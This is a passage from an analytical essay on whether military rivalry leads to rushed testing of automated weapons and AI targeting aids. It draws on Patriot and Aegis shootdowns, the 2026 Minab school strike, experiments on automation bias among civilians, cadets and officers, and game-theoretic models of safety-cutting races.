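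About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as one was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly. Hawley does not say how long the officer had to decide, though he describes the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as very short.

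According to the Defense Science Board's summary and Hawley's 2007 report, the Patriot system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, Hawley instead blames a false track caused by radar interference, and Ding likewise describes "ghost tracks" that appeared when several Patriot radars worked close together. The difference matters to engineers because better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would not necessarily remove a track that doesn't correspond to a real object.

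The standby arrangement put a human decision before each shot, but the officer making the decision did not realise or remember what his order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had failed to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

### How known faults reached the field

Both the IFF trouble and the misclassifications had appeared before. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley reported that Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. Later software did not fully correct this problem, and crew training did not cover it.

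His explanation is that testers and developers assumed operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested that assumption. Army testing rules treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the system worked. When operators did badly in a test, officials tended to call it a training problem that units could deal with later. Most of those problems then went unaddressed.

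Patriot came out of the 1991 Gulf War with a high reputation, and Hawley says the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that automatic operation would lead to trouble. Ding recounts that during the war, a Patriot system failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The system failed because a timing error had grown while its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer running so long.

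Hawley concluded that the 2003 crews had shown automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. He wrote that Patriot's culture had taught people to trust the system "without question". The Army's board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Hawley had an interest in seeing his old warnings confirmed, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

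That is good evidence about the training, but weaker evidence about what the crews were thinking. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, with a missile symbol on the display, no IFF reply and no information about the wider situation. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust might have fired too. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information.

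Alarms were also less reliable because friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mistakes just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In this war it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead, the same four false alarms would have made up fewer than one in 200. Firing at every alarm suits a massed missile attack, for which the Defense Science Board thought such a design necessary, but it is dangerous when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

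The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army changed the software, the chain of command and some of the training. But in a later test of the new software, Hawley found the same kinds of mistakes "all-too-frequent", and they were mostly ignored in the request to release it. In 2017, he wrote that they still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

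### When the crew misread good data

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after the ship's radar operators mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people aboard the plane died. The *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters looking into reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

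The ship's Aegis combat system automated much of the process of classifying targets and matching weapons to them. The official inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry and congressional hearings mostly blamed human error under stress, including the crew's tendency to see the attack they expected.

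Ding traces the error further back, to the design of the display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He was overruled, so operators in combat had to work this out in their heads by comparing readings taken at different times. In one reconstruction, the computer also gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for a falling altitude.

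More operator control was the remedy proposed for Patriot, whose crews would have done better to doubt their computer. It would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the operators' judgement had already overridden good data. That crew would have done better to believe their computer, or at least to check its altitude readings again, and clearer displays might have helped.

Aegis testing had not prepared the *Vincennes* for the conditions it faced during the shootdown. Three weeks afterwards, congressional auditors published criticisms of the tests based on interviews with people they had questioned earlier that year. In the sea trials, threats came from a predictable direction, and crews could tell a test was about to start when aircraft left the area. The auditors had finished the interviews in March, before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced what they heard.

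### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports of an early US military finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data.

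Just Security describes evidence pointing to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which is not an autonomous weapon, and no public account suggests that the missile selected the school as a target. The software at issue is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Reporters have established that American forces used it heavily in the campaign, but not that it proposed this target.

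O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, and argue that such a pace can overwhelm people's capacity to verify each target. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long someone spent checking each target, because many analysts can work at once and some targets had been on the lists for years. Investigators would need the record for the school to know whether anyone had time to check that target.

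Press reports mostly blame the data. The site once belonged to a naval base. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. The military kept revalidating the building as a target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine.

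Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. Former officials quoted by Military Times agreed, blaming people who had supplied Maven with stale data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* disputes such a sharp division between human error and technology. Such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to check it, so in the paper's view, feeding in outdated information would itself be a failure to configure the platform properly. That view seems right for assurance purposes, because a targeting system includes its data and the people who maintain them. Testing the software alone would have missed this fault.

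Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic and built into Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Both companies have reason to play down their part. Amodei's answer also suggests that a company may be unable to investigate an accident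 involving its model when the model is inside a military system.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its findings, but it had not done so as of November 26, 2026. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress publicly demanded the results in July. A US official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

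### Looking for haste

Good evidence that haste caused an accident would show that someone skipped or shortened a particular check to save time, and that the check would probably have caught the fault. To blame international competition, investigators would also need to show that fear of a rival caused the hurry. A crew having only a minute to decide does not show that the system was developed in haste, because an incoming missile leaves little time however long engineers spent on testing.

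There is some evidence of wartime hurry in the Tornado case. The battery was operating before its communications equipment had arrived, and the British board thought better information would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The F/A-18 case suggests hurry more strongly. Commanders introduced the standby arrangement in the middle of a war, days before it failed, and the officer in charge did not understand how it worked with automatic mode. Hawley does not say whether anyone had rehearsed the arrangement.

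But the classification faults were years old, and the Army had 12 years between its two wars with Iraq to fix them. Hawley and Ding both blame a procurement process in which operators try out a system only when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. Hawley says officials ran that process to meet schedules and budgets. This is a kind of haste, but it occurs in peacetime, without a rival about to overtake. Ding does quote congressional auditors who said the Army had thought it "necessary to proceed" with producing an earlier Patriot despite major problems in tests, but the quotation does not include the Army's reason.

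The *Vincennes* fits the same pattern. The Navy awarded the main Aegis contract in 1969, almost two decades before the shootdown. The crew was in a hurry that morning, but Ding offers no evidence that designers left out the altitude display because they were racing the Soviet Union.

The most direct allegation concerns Minab. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform itself displayed alerts. If so, the software prompted a check that people chose not to make, which is closer to the *Vincennes* than to Patriot. However, the sources are anonymous, and the analyst's note had gone unheeded since 2019, long before the pressure of the war. A log showing when the alerts appeared, who dismissed them and what reasons they gave would be far better evidence.

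Fewer people may also have been available to make such checks. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. It is not known whether a larger staff would have reviewed this target.

Developing software quickly does not always make it less safe. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software that began to falter as traffic grew. Its developers, who were already working closely with the users, fixed it within 12 hours. Ding uses the case to argue that frequent contact with users reduces accidents. The case covers only one mission, and a mistake would probably have caused an aircraft to be diverted rather than shot down.

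### Accidents without a denominator

Investigators study the accidents they know about, such as the downing of a British aircraft, but a Patriot operator who overrules a false alarm may leave no public trace. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls in the 1991 war, none of which ended in the loss of an aircraft. If someone had collected those cases systematically, the Army might have learned more from the war than it did from its apparent success.

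Investigations may also stop before they examine a system's design. Ding observes that serving officers usually staff military boards of inquiry and tend to avoid design questions that would implicate senior procurement officials. The official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Secrecy also limits outside review. Hawley could read the Army's classified reports on Patriot, but most outsiders must rely on the passages that he and others have quoted.

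The Patriot's error rate depends on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which makes three out of 12, or 25%. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 41,000 flights and some 60 Patriot units, units could have observed friendly aircraft potentially millions of times. Two shootdowns in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million. All these figures can be correct, but only the 18% measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, because the battery in the F-16 incident did not fire.

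The public has even less information about Maven. It knows of 13,000 targets in total and one notorious mistake, at Minab, but not how many other targets were wrong, how many bad suggestions people rejected, or how often they corrected an error the software had missed. Without those counts, nobody can tell from Minab whether the software made such mistakes more or less common.

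## What experiments and surveys show about human trust

Experimenters can collect the counts that are missing for Maven because they decide which pieces of advice are wrong, give the advice to hundreds of people, and record who follows it.

### Measuring trust

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to measure trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". The results depend on how researchers define trust. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) distinguished trust in a system's reliability from interpersonal trust, which resembles trust in a colleague.

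Researchers can also measure reliance by counting how often people follow advice, but to find out whether trust is calibrated, they have to check whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Suppose an adviser sorts aircraft into friendly and enemy, and is right 90% of the time. Anna always follows it, so she gets 90 aircraft in 100 right. Ben follows it for a random half of the aircraft and uses his own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, for the rest. He gets 45 right by following the advice and 35 by himself, for a total of 80, which is 10 fewer than Anna even though she never catches the adviser's mistakes.

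Then an enemy learns to fool the adviser, and its accuracy drops to 60%. Anna now gets 60 right and Ben 65. Both follow the advice as often as before, so measuring only how often they follow it would not show that Anna now relies on it too much. Both would gain most from noticing when the adviser is wrong. Someone who followed the original adviser on the 90 aircraft it got right, and judged the other ten on their own, would get about 97 right.

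### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's.

Respondents completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In each test round, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst in eight of the nine conditions, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random who gave the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

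Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that how often people changed their answers after advice from an AI varied with their background in AI. They measured background by combining quiz answers, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that novices avoid AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

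The first two steps of that curve are plausible, but the last needs more evidence. People with the most AI background switched even less often than the novices, so by this measure alone they look like the most averse group. A better measure is whether their switches helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant switches corrected a mistake for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. That is a real improvement in calibration, but the group at the top of the scale is small, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

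The task was also hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably defer to an adviser that seems competent, so not every switch to a wrong answer reflects a bias towards machines.

Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. This had little effect on people whose general trust in AI was below the median and a substantially larger effect on those above it. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for an untested one.

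### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to check the advice themselves.

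The civilians switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so these figures understate how often participants followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in rounds where the advice was wrong, civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

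Cadets had also scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, so wrong advice must have contradicted the cadets' first answers more often. This gave them more chances to be misled, yet they followed wrong advice less.

The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after the analysis controlled for cadet status. Cadets may simply be more used to making decisions under pressure, or less inclined to change their minds.

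The cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", or rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates the problem, because they counted a person as following advice only if he switched his answer to match it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every such round, including those in which a cadet had no reason to switch because he had identified the aircraft correctly and then received matching advice from the AI.

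### What moves officers' trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers include future generals and admirals, whereas cadets will first command small units. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers had mostly described attitudes without testing what caused them.

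Lushenko asked each officer to imagine a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. He described nine versions of the technology, varying nine features at random, including its purpose, precision, autonomy and oversight. The officers rated their trust in each version, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected trust on average.

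| Change in the imagined technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian casualties, instead of two at most | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence, instead of striking targets | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

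Autonomy and purpose also interacted, and trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. But officers trusted shared control more than manual operation, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They trusted American regulation almost as much as international regulation, which suggests they may have cared more about whether the technology was overseen than about who oversaw it.

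Lushenko defines trust as willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The large effect of civilian casualties suggests that many officers were judging something other than the technology's reliability. One wrote, "I distrust fielding any system that can cause 1k–2k civilian casualties" to save at most two soldiers. This officer might have objected precisely because he expected the system to work as described.

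Cadets seem to share the officers' reluctance to hand decisions over entirely. Lushenko finds this reluctance in an earlier study with Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

### Telling people about a rival

Few experiments directly test the effect of a rival. The clearest is *AI on the Battlefield?*, which surveyed 2,500 Americans. Those who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of such weapons. Americans have little reason to fear an ally's weapons, so some respondents may have taken other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable. Competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people who want to keep up with a rival do not necessarily oppose an agreement with it.

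*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) links the result to how American defence officials describe competition with China. The poll gives only a rough idea of how much a rival changes opinion, because it did not randomly assign people to hear about a rival or not, and the wording of the second question may have suggested which answer was reasonable.

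Lushenko found no such effect among officers. Their trust was about the same whether China and Russia had adopted the technology or American allies and partners had. Some officers even felt less confident when an adversary had it, and one pointed out that China might have developed ways to counter it.

These results are compatible because the public surveys measured support for the United States developing a weapon, while Lushenko asked whether officers would trust one. A person can believe that a rival's programme makes a weapon necessary without believing that it makes the weapon reliable. Also, every officer had already imagined a war against a strong enemy, so naming China may have added little to the threat.

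Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended an experiment in which Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when he presented them as necessary. Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey had found widespread opposition, objected that he had asked people to consider only short-term military need and to ignore harm to civilians and longer-term dangers. Horowitz replied that people form opinions on foreign policy while hearing arguments from politicians and campaigners, so it is worth testing how they respond. His approach is more useful for studying the effects of rivalry, because officials do argue that a competitor leaves them no choice. But people in real debates also hear the other side, and an experiment in which they read one argument once may exaggerate its lasting effect.

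A correlational survey points the same way as the public experiments, but weakly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of these uses. Each additional point of distrust was associated with only about 0.05 of a point more support, both measured on seven-point scales. A general belief that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with support, at 0.45 of a point.

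Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful, and therefore want their own side to have it, but they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this from other explanations. In all nine countries, the least popular of the six uses was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, though its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain.

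### Tolerance of error

For testing, the rate of mistakes people will accept matters as well as their support for building a weapon. Rivalry would be more dangerous if it increased both.

People pay attention to error rates. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Most respondents disliked the autonomous drone at first, but preferences shifted quickly towards it when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling respondents that military commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths did not reduce opposition.

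In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that some attitudes to autonomous weapons depend on results, especially on how well the weapons protect civilians, which helps explain why such opinions can change. They also found that moral conviction is common. People who object to any machine deciding to kill have no reason to change their minds when its error rate falls.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China, but information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

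This is mildly reassuring, since people did not become more willing to use the weapons when the enemy was a state. But an aggressive state is not the same as a competitor about to field a better weapon, and neither experiment tested whether people tolerate more mistakes when they learn of such a competitor. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, an experiment on the programme of an April 2026 conference, comes closer by examining how perceived threat affects Americans' views of moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled war.

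### Can training and information improve calibration?

The cadets provide the best numbers on training. If their education accounted for the whole gap between them and the civilians, it would prevent about ten mistakes for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. But West Point also selects its students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser was extensively tested, and 4.6% when they heard it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of justified confidence, because the cadets paid attention to testing rather than to whether the adviser was a human or a machine. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the effect is troubling because the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

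The same habit could cause trouble if an office shortens its trials to keep up with a rival but still describes the weapon as extensively tested. Well-trained officers may then be misled more than people who ignore such descriptions, because their trust is well calibrated only if the assurance behind it is sound.

An operator also cannot learn from a general description which answers to doubt. The system would have to display an accurate confidence level for each identification. Suppose it marks 20 of every 100 identifications as doubtful, and those 20 include eight of its ten mistakes. An operator who concentrated on those 20 might catch most of the errors. But if enemy decoys cause mistakes that the system marks with high confidence, the display will direct the operator's attention to the wrong identifications. Neither aircraft experiment tested such a display.

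Explanations do not reliably help either, and they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too mentally demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

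Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a targeting aid may therefore make its operators worse at catching the remaining mistakes, but the improvement can still be worth making. If the aid's mistakes fall from ten in 100 to two, and the share the operator catches falls from nine in ten to half, one mistake gets through in either case. If the operator still catches more than half, fewer mistakes get through with the better aid.

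### Pilots in automated air combat

Researchers have also measured trust while people work alongside a machine. One goal of the programme behind the X-62A flights was to "build and calibrate trust", according to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*. Its researchers modelled trust using pilots' physiological data and interactions with the system, as Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* reported. They planned to compare that trust with the dogfighting software's capabilities, which would show whether the trust was calibrated.

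Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid meant to direct pilots' attention during automated combat manoeuvres. With the aid, pilots performed their other tasks better while the aircraft flew, reported a lighter mental workload and trusted the automation more. This is encouraging for pilots who must supervise an aircraft and manage a battle at once. But greater trust is an improvement only if the automation is trustworthy, and a test of calibration would also have to include occasions when the automation fails.

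Even real flights can be hard to interpret. Kohler reported that the X-62A's safety pilots never switched off the AI, which may show that the AI flew well, that the pilots trusted it, or both.

### From the survey to the battlefield

Participants in the aircraft experiments were in no danger. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for completing the survey, and they were not penalized for wrong identifications. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, believed that a missile was coming at them. Real danger might make an officer check a recommendation more carefully, or leave him too frightened and busy to check it at all.

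The experiments also captured only one kind of over-reliance, acting on bad advice. They could not capture the opposite kind, overlooking a real threat because the machine has not raised an alarm. Ten short rounds are too few to show how months of smooth operation affect an operator's attention.

Stated trust does not reliably predict what officers will do under orders. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can approve a weapon they distrust. They may do so because their superiors want it or because they think the alternative is worse. Both reasons become stronger if a rival seems close to fielding a similar system, and a survey of trust would not detect the change.

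None of these studies included the officials who decide when testing ends. Researchers could run a more direct experiment by giving such officials identical test results, telling half of them that a rival was about to field a similar weapon, and comparing how many more trials each group demanded.

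## What mathematical models of races predict about safety

To model the same decision, theorists specify what each competitor stands to gain and lose by cutting its tests short, then calculate what it would do if it cared only about those gains and losses.

### A race between two states

In an invented game, two states are each developing an armed drone, and the first to field one gains 100 points. Each state can finish its tests or cut them short. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts them short, it wins 80% of the time. A fully tested drone has a 2% chance of a serious accident, and one with shortened tests has a 10% chance. A state whose drone has a serious accident loses L points, whether or not it won the race.

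When both states test, each can expect 50 points from the race minus 2% of L, or 46 points if L is 200. The table gives one state's average result for each pair of choices.

| This state's choice | Rival tests | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Test, L = 200 | 46 | 16 |
| Cut, L = 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Test, L = 500 | 40 | 10 |
| Cut, L = 500 | 30 | 0 |

With L at 200, cutting is better whatever the rival does. A state that cuts gets 60 instead of 46 if its rival tests, and 30 instead of 16 if its rival cuts. Both states therefore cut and get 30 each, although they would have got 46 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though neither government has misjudged the risks.

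When L is 500, testing is better whatever the rival does. Cutting always adds 30 points to a state's expected winnings and 8 percentage points to its accident risk, so testing is better whenever 8% of L is more than 30, that is, when L is above 375.

The switching point depends just as much on the other numbers. It would be 750 if the prize were 200, and 125 if a state that cut corners against a careful rival won only 60% of the time.

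L includes only the losses the state cares about. Suppose an accident does 500 points of harm, but 300 of them fall on foreign civilians whom the government ignores. The government will then act as if L were 200, and will cut safety.

An accident might also hurt the rival, for example by starting a war. If each state loses L whichever state's drone causes the accident, the switch still comes at 375, because neither state controls the other's testing. But with L at 200, two states that both cut testing get about 10 points each instead of 30.

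*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. It concludes that the size of a catastrophe that both sides would suffer doesn't affect their decisions. This makes sense if the rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, because holding back would give up the prize without making anyone safer. If holding back reduces the total risk, the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision.

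### When knowing more is dangerous

In the invented game, the two states are equally good at building drones, and both know it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both assumptions. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

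A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that e is 1, every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by going just below 0.2. The second team would prefer the resulting 20% chance of success, because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader foresees this and cuts its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team could overtake only by abandoning all precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the second team would get something from the leader's success, so the leader could keep its safety at 0.6.

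If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams don't know their own capabilities either, no team knows that it is weak and needs to take risks.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for two teams:

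| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls as μ rises, because skimping on safety then makes less difference to who wins. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. It is usually highest when they know every team's capabilities, but in the last row, where enmity and μ are both low, it is higher when they know only their own.

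*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but changes the rule for winning. Because research involves luck, the side with the lower score has some chance of coming first. That chance depends on a number, m, called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 73% when m is 10, and 99% when m is 50. The original model is the case in which m is infinite.

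Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting safety slightly then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart in capability see that they need not rush, while states that learn they are close see that a small cut in safety could win the race. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

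So the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* holds for bitter rivals in a decisive race, but not for races in general. To use the result, a government would need to know m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to quantify. They suggest looking at how sure officials and scientists sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was putting more into speed and relatively less into safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity.

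They also match four historical episodes to the four combinations of public or private information and a small or large gap. One is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. These four chosen cases can illustrate the model but hardly test it. The missile case is also mainly about how many weapons the United States built, so it offers little evidence on whether anyone skipped tests.

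In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. One of their extensions also counts the loser's safety, which suits weapons better because an army that fields its drones second can still have accidents with them. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care. In another extension, they assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

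### Leaders and laggards

States in these models choose a level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can also wait. Two states learn about a technology in steps that come at random times. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. The most powerful version carries the greatest risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the third and last step can deploy safely.

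In *Racing to the Precipice*, a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability is most dangerous when the top two teams are close. Stafford and colleagues found that a smaller gap can either raise or lower the danger. A state that is behind has only crude technology, which it can deploy only at high risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it may become more careful. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this effect out because its teams never gain knowledge.

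Their result depends on enmity multiplied by what they call low-tech performance, which is roughly the chance that the laggard's crude version would settle the contest:

- If the product is high, the laggard gambles, and the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie.
- If it is in the middle, the laggard holds off until it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous.
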